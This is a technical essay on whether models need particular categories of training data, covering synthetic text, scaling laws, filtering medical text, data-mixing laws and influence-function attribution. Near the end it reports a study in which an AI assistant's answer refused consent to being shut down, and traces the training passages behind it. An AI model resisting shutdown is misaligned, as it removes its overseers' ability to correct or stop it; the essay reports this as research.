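### Synthetic text and the models that write it

Synthetic text could remove the limit on how much permitted text is available. About 40% of the training tokens for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 were synthetic, and another 15% came from web pages that a model had rewritten (Abdin et al., 2024). Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o, which had generated much of this text, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The small model in *It's All Training* was trained on synthetic text alone and beat its web-trained counterparts.

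Phi-4 did badly on obscure facts, answering about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, while GPT-4o answered about 39%. Part of the gap is due to Phi-4's smaller size, but in Microsoft's ablations, models trained on purely synthetic mixtures also did worse on tests of knowledge. Synthetic physics exercises, however many are generated, may never mention a minor novelist. Phi-4's developers kept some web text in the mixture, along with books and academic papers they had acquired, so it is not an example of a model built without books.

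A more basic problem is that GPT-4o was probably trained on copyrighted text too, since OpenAI had told the House of Lords months before releasing it that leading models needed such text. If so, a model trained on GPT-4o's output has avoided the books only in the sense that nobody copied them into its corpus, and it may still depend on them indirectly.

If a developer may use an existing generator as a substitute, it can reach the threshold without copying any books, so books are not necessary for its model. This doesn't show that the industry as a whole could do without books, because somebody had to train the generator on them. Somebody also had to train the model that rewrote toxic text, but the aim there was to keep abuse out of the new model, and the rewriter could do that whatever it had trained on. Authors mostly want control over their work and payment for it, so they gain very little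 if one company trains on their books without permission and a hundred others train on its output.

How much the generator's own training data matters depends on its task. A model that turns a Wikipedia article into questions and answers takes most of the facts from the article and mainly adds fluency, which it could probably have learned from open text. But if it writes a short story without a source text, it has to draw on the stories it was trained on.

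An experiment could test whether synthetic text can replace copyrighted books without relying on a generator trained on them. Researchers would train one generator on a corpus that includes copyrighted books and another on openly licensed text, as with Comma, and adjust the training until the two had about the same general capability. Each generator would then turn the same open documents into synthetic text, and the researchers would train a new model on each collection. If the two new models scored the same, synthetic text would have replaced the books without relying on them. If the model trained on the second generator's text fell behind, for example mainly in fiction or dialogue, that capability would still depend on the books, at least with that generator and recipe.

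## What scaling laws say about the value of a category

Most of the ablations described so far compare models of a single, fairly small size, but the disputes are about much larger models, which few developers would train twice to test a category. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, for how loss falls as a developer uses more computing power or data. It helps researchers judge how serious a rise in loss from removing a category is, and whether it would probably grow or shrink in a larger model.

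### Turning a gap in loss into compute

In its simplest form, a scaling law is

$$L(F) = E + kF^{-\gamma}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $F$ is the computing power used in training and $k$ is a constant. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word. The rest is the reducible loss, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly it falls.

The exponent $\gamma$ is usually small, so even a slight improvement in loss takes a lot of compute. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.05 and removing a category raises the reducible loss by 5%. An unfiltered model would have the same loss if the developer had trained it with a smaller amount of compute, $F'$, where

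$$\left(\frac{F'}{F}\right)^{-0.05} = 1.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{F}{F'} = 1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$$

$F'$ is the filtered model's effective compute, and the developer used 2.7 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the exponent $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the same 5% gap would give a ratio of only 1.6.

The estimated value of a category also depends on which text the researchers use to measure loss. Removing cookery pages might not noticeably change a model's average loss on web text, but could greatly reduce the model's effective compute on recipes.

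### Removing medicine at six model sizes

The most detailed measurement of this kind is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages with and without medical text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small can't show dangerous capabilities. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology and human physiology as medical, but not public health or psychiatry.

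They tried two kinds of filter. A document filter discards every page that a classifier labels as medical. It removed 18% of the pages, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. It also missed many passing mentions, because about 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. A token filter works on the medical tokens within each page. Its milder form leaves them in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stricter form also replaces them with a blank marker.

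On medical research articles, the largest model trained with the strict token filter did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With the document filter, the fraction was about 1/30. Developers usually increase model size and training data together, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the token-filtered model was equivalent to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model to one with about 330 million.

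The figure of 7,000 is the less certain of the two. Rathi and Radford estimated it from a line through the unfiltered models' results, but by the same rule their largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as their smallest, so the estimate seems to lie well outside the range they measured. A large slowdown can also correspond to a fairly modest gap in loss. If the exponent were 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a 56% rise in reducible loss.

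Other tests confirm that the models had lost medical knowledge. With either kind of filter, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Another language model graded answers to common health questions, and scored the token-filtered models' answers ten to twenty times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. In other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

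Filtering medical text out of pretraining data does not necessarily make it harder for a model to learn to refuse medical questions, although some researchers argue that a model has to see toxic text to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with the strict token filter refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

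The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model only had to notice words it had never learned to predict. Noticing unfamiliar words wouldn't work as well for abuse, because most words in an abusive message also occur in harmless text. It also doesn't help a model tell one kind of medicine from another. Small filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to teach a filtered model to refuse questions about only one of those fields.

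The slowdown was greater in larger models, as in the protein models trained without viruses. The slowdown can grow with model size even if the gap in loss stays constant. For example, if the gap stays at 0.1 while larger models cut the reducible loss from 2.0 to 1.0, the gap rises from 5% to 10% of the reducible loss. At an exponent of 0.05, the slowdown then rises from 2.7-fold to 6.7-fold. Whether or not the gap grew, training a larger model on the filtered text did not make up for the missing medical text.

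Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few medical passages that a filter misses, or from examples in its prompt. Their own results are slight evidence for this. When they fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text, larger models needed less of it, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones.

### When more data stops helping

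Researchers can also plot performance against the amount of data to decide when a developer should stop collecting it. In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022) proposed this as a way to apply the legal principle of data minimisation. They worked with recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film or business from that person's and other people's past ratings.

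Such a system typically goes through three phases. With very little data, it performs poorly. Its error then falls steadily as the data grows, roughly following a power law, and eventually levels off. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that collecting personal data in this last phase is hard to justify as "necessary". Their rule is to stop when

$$-\frac{d\sigma}{dn} \le t$$

where $\sigma$ is the system's error after $n$ ratings and $t$ is the smallest improvement per rating that justifies collecting more. The developer collects a small batch, retrains the system on samples of different sizes, fits a curve to the results and checks its slope. If the slope is still steep enough, the developer collects another batch.

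The type of curve fitted greatly affects how much data is collected. In one test on business reviews, collection was to stop once squared error was improving by less than 0.2 per million ratings. Someone who knew the whole curve would have stopped after collecting 42% of the available ratings. The researchers stopped at 41% when they fitted a separate power law to each phase, and at 25% when they used a curve with an exponential cut-off. With a single power law they collected 62%, because the fitted curve kept falling after the real error had begun to level off. A regulator shown such a curve should therefore ask how the developer chose it. Shanmugam and colleagues add that a developer acting in bad faith could pick a type of model that needs a lot of personal data.

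The rule sets a limit on marginal benefit, so it can show that another million posts would add little, but not that a model would fall below a required score without them. It also gives every rating the same sensitivity and leaves out substitutes. A developer could still use it to judge a pilot study on volunteers' posts.

### Predicting loss from the mixture of sources

A language model learns from many sources, and with a fixed number of training tokens, more text from one means less from the others. Data-mixing laws predict loss from each source's share. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed two. The simpler one is

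$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i c_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}}$$

where $h_i$ is the share of source $i$, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results of small training runs. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

The term with the sum describes how sources can replace one another. If books contribute 2 to the sum for a test and everything else contributes 3, the term is 1/5, or 0.2. Without books it would be 1/3, or about 0.33, minus whatever the developer gained by giving the books' share to other sources. A source matters a lot if few others contribute to the same test.

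Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the loss of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on new mixtures. The simpler law's average error was 0.3% on one collection of web pages, 0.8% on books and 2.1% on scientific papers. These errors matter more than their size suggests, because a 1% error in loss corresponds to about a 1.5-fold error in compute if half the loss is reducible and the exponent is 0.05.

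Using such a law to predict the effect of removing a source is riskier still. When fitting the laws, the researchers kept every source's share above a minimum of about 10%, so a prediction for 0% extrapolates beyond the shares they tested. A few small training runs without the source would help check the prediction.

The simpler law also assumes that changing the mixture changes the loss by the same amount at every model size. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, points out that the best mixture for a small model would then also be the best for a large one. In the viral protein results, removal raised the loss more in larger models, which doesn't fit this assumption. Shukor and colleagues' second law lets the effect of the mixture vary with scale, but it was not consistently more accurate than the simpler law and had larger errors on books and code.

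Researchers are still revising these formulas. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that existing methods set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a law that produced better mixtures than four earlier methods, including Shukor and colleagues' simpler law. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports successful tests on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. But a formula can produce a good mixture without accurately predicting the damage from removing a source, and a claim that the source is necessary requires that prediction to be accurate.

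### Thresholds in learning facts

These formulas describe smooth curves, but a model may learn almost nothing from a source until its share of the training data passes a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, employer and three other facts, and tested how many of these facts the models could recall.

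Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the training text, and began to improve only above 30%. In a test with more biographies, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts at 30% and about 80% of them at 40%. Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. One small model still recalled almost none of the biographies after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

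The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever reduces its overall loss most. For a small model, general patterns in web text are worth more than a stranger's birth date. The biographies become worth storing only when they are common enough, or when the model is large enough that further patterns bring little benefit. From this, Gu and colleagues derive how common a fact must be for a model of size $M$ to learn it:

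$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent with which the loss on web text falls as models grow. They predicted an overall exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15. With the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. The threshold for real facts from Wikipedia also generally fell with size in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 model families.

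An ablation on a small model could therefore find that removing a category of facts makes no difference, because the model didn't learn them even from the full corpus. A larger model might learn them only from the full corpus, and an even larger one might learn them from what the filter missed. If a filter removes 98% of the category and the remaining 2% covers the same facts evenly, each fact appears one-fiftieth as often. By the measured relationship, a model about 30 times as large could still learn them. Nobody has shown that the relationship extends that far for real text, but learning from what the filter missed is one way the trend in medicine could reverse.

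Using fewer distinct documents from a category can also help a model learn from it. The researchers discarded 44% of the biographies but kept the category's share of the corpus constant, so the model saw each remaining biography more often. Recall rose from near zero to about 40%. A model might therefore learn more from fewer people's data, although it would probably memorise more about those people.

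### Do small experiments predict large models?

Developers routinely compare corpora on small models before choosing one for a large model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this practice with ten training sets and six test sets. Training sets that gave lower losses in models with 57 million parameters generally also did so in models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. This was true even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

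The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, were poor predictors on two of the six test sets, TriviaQA and SQuAD (which requires finding answers in a passage). The TriviaQA result would make sense if the smallest models were below the threshold for learning many of the facts. Thresholds may matter less in most of these comparisons, because the researchers changed the entire training set instead of removing a small part of it.

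*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can predict which corpus will produce the better large model. The study covered models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 corpora. Some of the corpora were versions of one collection with its code, its mathematics and code, or its Reddit posts removed. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also produced the better large model, compared with 50% by chance. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

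A claim about one category may be harder to check than this figure suggests. Some of the 25 corpora differ greatly in quality, so the better one in a pair is easy to identify. Two versions of a corpus that differ only by one modest category are much closer in quality, and rankings based on small models are probably wrong more often for such pairs. Picking the right corpus also doesn't show how much better it is. A developer could correctly predict that books help without knowing whether they add half a point or five points.

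The accuracy of predictions also varied greatly between tests. Small models predicted results well on school science questions, but predictions for BoolQ became useful only with nearly the full compute of the largest models. Social IQA was hard to predict at every size. Meta reportedly measured the benefit of pirated books on BoolQ and Social IQA, so if it used small models, the gains may not show how much the books helped its larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions on several tests by measuring the probability a small model gave to the right answer, instead of whether it chose that answer. This raised prediction accuracy on two programming tests from about chance to 80%, but didn't help with mathematics.

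Training settings can also distort comparisons between corpora. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 corpora, including six that each left out one source from the Pile. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. For one pair of similar web corpora, a slightly higher learning rate reversed their ranking.

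They then compared small models' rankings of the corpora with those of larger models whose settings were tuned for each corpus. The correlation between the rankings (1 would mean they were identical) was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. High learning rates can have side effects that depend on the corpus and the model, and lower rates reduce these effects.

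The filtered corpus should get its own tuning, because the definition of necessity allows any recipe within the budget and settings shared with the full corpus may suit the full corpus better. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should judge each corpus by the best model it can produce. Training at low learning rates, as they propose, takes little compute and can show which corpus produces the better model, but not how much better.

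The largest models in these three studies had about a billion parameters. Leading commercial models are far larger, so predicting what a category adds to one of them from these results requires extrapolating well beyond the sizes the researchers tested.

### More expensive or impossible

A developer who says that a model needs a category of data might mean that training without it would take more compute, or that no amount of compute would be enough. In the first case, the loss of models trained without the category eventually falls to the target as they scale, and in the second it levels off above the target. A few training runs may not show which will happen. The table gives two invented scaling curves for models trained without a category.

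| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss if it keeps falling | Loss if it levels off at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.49 |

A developer whose largest run used 100 units of compute could hardly tell the curves apart, because differences of 0.03 or less might be due to chance. But if the target is a loss of 2.1, the first curve reaches it at about 400,000 units and the second never does.

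In the medical experiment, filtered models kept improving as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. If that continued, the largest token-filtered model would need more than 7,000 times its original compute to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart. Under the usual rule of scaling model size and data equally, both the model and its filtered training text would have to be at least 84 times as large. Medical text is therefore necessary for that level of performance on any realistic budget if developers can only add more of the same filtered text, though a few licensed textbooks might be a much cheaper remedy.

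For some facts, the loss probably levels off. A model can work out some medicine from biology and chemistry, but not the brand name of a new drug if no remaining text mentions it. More compute wouldn't help the model learn that name, though a search tool or a single document might.

If a category only saves compute, a developer can estimate its value in dollars. Suppose leaving out a set of books cuts the effective compute of a $10 million training run by a factor of 2.7, and models trained without the books improve with compute at the same rate as models trained with them. Making up the loss would cost about $17 million more, if the developer has enough other text. A court could compare that sum with the price of licensing the books, and a data protection authority could compare the equivalent sum for user data with the cost of asking users for consent.

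## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Measuring what each of a hundred categories adds takes at least a hundred extra training runs, which require a lot of compute even for small models. Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, and several need only the finished model and its training data. The best known is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how strongly a single observation affects an estimate. Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

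### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Let $\theta^*$ be the best parameters. Now give example $j$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) + \varepsilon \, \ell_j(\theta)$ instead, and call the new best parameters $\theta(\varepsilon)$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it.

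A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases, and at a minimum it is zero. For every small $\varepsilon$, therefore,

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \, \nabla \ell_j(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Since the left-hand side is always zero, its rate of change with $\varepsilon$ is zero too. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*)$$

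Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move away from $\theta^*$. If $f$ is some output of the model, such as its loss on a test question, the chain rule gives $df/d\varepsilon = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_j$. Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$, which cancels the minus sign:

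$$f(\text{without } j) - f(\text{with } j) \approx \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*)$$

If $f$ is a test loss, a positive result means the model would do worse without the example. The sign convention differs between papers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define influence as the effect of adding an example, while Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define it as the effect of removing one.

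The gradient $\nabla \ell_j$ describes how the example pulls on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into the movement of the parameters when the example is removed. They move less when many other examples pull them towards the same values, because the average loss then curves more steeply there. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts this movement into a change in the output.

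The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around that point. These assumptions hold for some simple models, such as regularised logistic regression, but rarely for a neural network.

### The mean as a worked example

The formula has a second weakness even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose the model is one number $\theta$ that summarises $n$ values, and the loss on value $z_i$ is $\frac{1}{2}(z_i - \theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, $\mu$. The Hessian is 1, the gradient of the loss on $z_j$ is $\mu - z_j$, and the output is $\theta$, so the estimated effect of removing $z_j$ is $(\mu - z_j)/n$.

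To estimate the effect of removing $k$ values with mean $\bar{z}$, add up their separate influences, which gives $k(\mu - \bar{z})/n$. The true effect follows from arithmetic. The remaining $n - k$ values add up to $n\mu - k\bar{z}$, so the mean changes by

$$\frac{n\mu - k\bar{z}}{n-k} - \mu = \frac{k(\mu - \bar{z})}{n-k}$$

The estimate is therefore only $(n-k)/n$ times the true value. The table shows this for 1,000 values with a mean of 50, when the removed values have a mean of 60.

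| Values removed | True change in the mean | Sum of influences | Estimate as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01001 | −0.01 | 99.9% |
| 10 | −0.101 | −0.1 | 99% |
| 100 | −1.11 | −1 | 90% |
| 500 | −10 | −5 | 50% |
| 800 | −40 | −8 | 20% |

Each influence is calculated on the assumption that the other 999 values stay. When half the values are removed, each remaining value counts twice as much towards the mean, and adding up the influences doesn't account for this. The method can therefore be very inaccurate for a whole category even if it is almost perfect for a single example.

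Koh and colleagues study a correction that recalculates the Hessian from the remaining data. The correction is exact for the mean, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group, and for most models it is still an approximation.

The error for the mean depends only on how much data is removed, but for a language model it also depends on how much the documents overlap. In the hypothetical library of 100,000 books, the effects of removing books individually added up to less than a tenth of the effect of removing them together.

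### How well sums work for real groups

Koh and colleagues tested sums of influences on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups of related examples, such as those with similar features or those that all strongly affected the same test case. They then retrained a logistic regression model without each group in turn.

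The sums were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. One practical use was estimating how each paid worker's examples in a dataset of sentence pairs affected the model's performance. According to the estimates, the number of examples a worker had written didn't predict this effect. The estimates also ranked the workers fairly well, and their correlation with the actual effects was between 0.77 and 0.86.

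But Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data for which the sum had the opposite sign from a much more accurate estimate. They couldn't fully explain why real datasets behaved so much better, and they left open whether neural networks would behave as well.

If the ranking is reliable, a developer could use it to decide which of fifty sources to investigate first. It would be less useful for judging whether removing a source would push the model below a threshold. If the model scores 5 points above the threshold, a predicted fall of 2 points doesn't show that it would stay above when the true fall could be 8.

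### Approximations for large networks

For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has a billion times a billion entries, which is too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC ignores connections between layers of the network. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs vary independently of the error signals that come back to the layer in training, which lets it replace one huge table with three much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the relevant part of $H$ has a trillion entries, while the three tables have about a million each. One describes how the inputs vary together, another describes how the error signals vary together, and the third corrects the scale of the result.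 Researchers also add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian, because a table with completely flat directions has no inverse.

TRAK, a method from 2023, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which can turn billions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The rest of the calculation uses the compressed gradients.

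Either way, someone has to compute a gradient for every training document under consideration. Doing this for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched a sample, usually of at least 10 million passages, and used each passage's gradient for dozens of questions at once. They probably missed some passages that mattered more than the ones they found.

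### What the estimates measure in a neural network

By 2020, researchers had found that influence estimates for neural networks often failed to predict what happened when they removed an example and retrained. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch to three causes. The estimate starts from the finished model, while a retrained model starts from scratch and can end up with quite different parameters. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to those of the finished model. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the model partly for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

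What the formula approximates instead, Bae and colleagues argue, is the solution to a different problem, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \; - \; \frac{1}{n} \ell_j(\theta) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the finished model's parameters and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from that model's prediction. The first term keeps the predictions as they were, the second makes the model worse at example $j$, and the third, with damping strength $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to where they were. In effect, a trained model forgets a little of one example and otherwise stays the same.

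The researchers checked this with five kinds of network trained on handwritten digits, removing a single random image each time. The influence estimates' correlation with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the solutions to the new problem ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The researchers concluded that influence functions accurately estimate the solutions to the new problem and are not inherently fragile, and that these estimates are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

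A necessity test is about a model that has never seen the category and may have learned the same things from other data. Making a finished model forget a little is a poor guide to how such a model would perform. Bae and colleagues also found that treating the response to removal as linear caused only minor error for one example, but the error grew sharply as they removed more of the data.

### Datamodels and Shapley values

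Other methods do retrain, but reuse the same models for many questions. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on:

$$\hat{f}(w) = b + \sum_i \beta_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if example $i$ was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't. To find the coefficients $\beta_i$, researchers train many models on random subsets and fit the formula to their outputs. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates relied on a similar reuse of randomly varied training sets.

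The coefficients describe the subsets rather than the full corpus. If each subset contains half of the data, a document with one duplicate will seem fairly important because the duplicate is missing half of the time, although the full corpus always contains it. A plain sum also can't represent two sources that can substitute for each other. For a necessity test, it would make more sense to include or exclude whole sources. With 20 sources, a few hundred small models might be enough to fit a formula that includes some interactions between pairs, though the results would still have to carry over to a larger model.

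Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a joint result among the participants. Imagine adding the sources to the corpus one at a time in a random order $\pi$, and let $v$ be the score of a model trained on the sources so far. The Shapley value of source $C$ is its average contribution when its turn comes:

$$\phi(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \big[ v(\text{sources before } C, \text{ plus } C) - v(\text{sources before } C) \big]$$

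Suppose a model scores 50% with neither books nor blogs, 70% with either of them, and 72% with both. The source added first raises the score by 20 points and the second raises it by 2, so each has a Shapley value of 11, the average of the two. The values add up to the full gain of 22 points, which makes the method attractive for sharing out payments. But removing the books would lower the score by only 2 points, and at a threshold of 70% neither source is necessary. A source can therefore have a high Shapley value even though a developer might easily do without it.

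Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 sources requires a model for each of about a million combinations, so researchers instead sample some of the orders in which sources can be added. Other shortcuts avoid retraining. Koh and colleagues mention that influence functions can approximate Shapley values, and *dattri-LLM* (2026), a paper about software for data attribution, cites a method that works within a single training run. Such a method can divide up credit for that run, but it doesn't test a model trained without the category.

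### Scoring the estimates, and MAGIC

Researchers usually score an attribution method by comparing its predictions with the results of actual retraining. They draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each. They then record each model's loss on a test example and use the attribution method to predict those losses. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses is called the linear datamodeling score.

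Predictions can get a perfect score and still be the wrong size. In the example of the mean, if every subset leaves out half of the values, each predicted change is exactly half of the true one, but the order is right, so the score is 1. Random subsets are also an easy case, because leaving out a random 1% of documents removes only about 1% of every category, and the model still sees most of the text on every topic.

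*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) may have the best scores so far for this kind of prediction. Its method gives every training example a weight, initially 1, and treats the whole training run as a function that turns the weights into a final output. It then works backwards from the last training step to the first, using the chain rule to calculate how a slightly different weight for each example at each step would have changed the final output, and adds up these contributions. The sum is the exact influence of each example on that particular run, calculated without approximating the Hessian. The researchers fix the random seed so that chance can't change the result.

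MAGIC was tested on an image classifier and two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. When random sets of 1% of the training images were left out, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes nearly correctly, while the older methods got even the order of magnitude wrong.

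These results are impressive, but Ilyas and Engstrom only fine-tuned the language models, and a few thousand instructions are far less data than a pretraining corpus. The predictions also got worse when they left out 20% of the data. Even an exact influence is only the slope of a curve at one point, and MAGIC extends it in a straight line, so it would make the same error about the mean as any other influence function.

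MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation for one test example as training the model. A developer could avoid repeating the calculation for every question in a benchmark by treating the average loss as one output. Even then, testing a single category would take less computation by retraining without it. MAGIC is worth using to compare many small groups of documents, because one calculation covers them all.

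### What researchers have found in language models

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the training passages that most raised the probability of particular answers. Checking the results by retraining would have taken too much compute, so they compared their estimates with solutions to a different problem, which Bae and colleagues had identified. They made this comparison only on smaller models.

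No single passage accounted for much of an answer. In the eight cases plotted, adding another copy of even the most influential passage would have multiplied the answer's probability by less than 2.7. However, in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

In larger models, the influential passages were also closer in meaning to the answers. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer but were about subjects such as Anglican bishops in colonial America. In the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was science fiction in which a crew leaves their spaceship's computer, Hal, behind. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. A developer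 trying to remove this behaviour might filter out stories about AI but would be unlikely to think of filtering out the passage about the man in the desert.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to compare factual recall with reasoning. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

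For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to a factual question 55% of the time, but the answer to a mathematical question only 7.4% of the time. For the larger model, whose factual questions were more obscure, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others of the same type, even when the numbers were different. When the models had to calculate the slope of a line, for example, the top 100 documents often included a formula or code for doing so. The models seem to have learned a method from these documents, whereas for facts they depended more on documents that stated the answer.

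This suggests that removing a particular answer from the corpus would matter much more for facts than for simple mathematics. The results also make code an obvious candidate for ablation. Documents from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the corpus. However, code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, and some of the most helpful documents explained the same procedures in ordinary mathematical notation. The study therefore doesn't show that a model needs code to do arithmetic.

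The 5 million documents were also only a sample. If a model had learned to calculate slopes from a few rare documents, the researchers might have missed them. They give good reasons to think this unlikely, such as the relevance of the documents they did find. When they checked the method by retraining, removing the most influential documents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but they ran this check only on fine-tuning data.

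### Checking attribution against filtered pretraining

Two papers from late 2026 tested influence functions on pretraining. The models were tiny by current standards, so the researchers could train them with and without the data in question.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find data that a model had learned from. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or connected a certain pair of names. One pattern was the use of words like "anymore", which need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). Without such sentences, the largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model had learned the pattern from those sentences, so a good attribution method should rank them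 highly.

The methods had mixed success. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the pattern. For words like "anymore" the figure was at most 51%. For "himself" and "herself" it was only 30%, although an ordinary keyword search got that pattern right every time. For facts such as the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names, in this case Poland and Warsaw. These results are still far better than picking sentences at random, and many of the examples without an exact match were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

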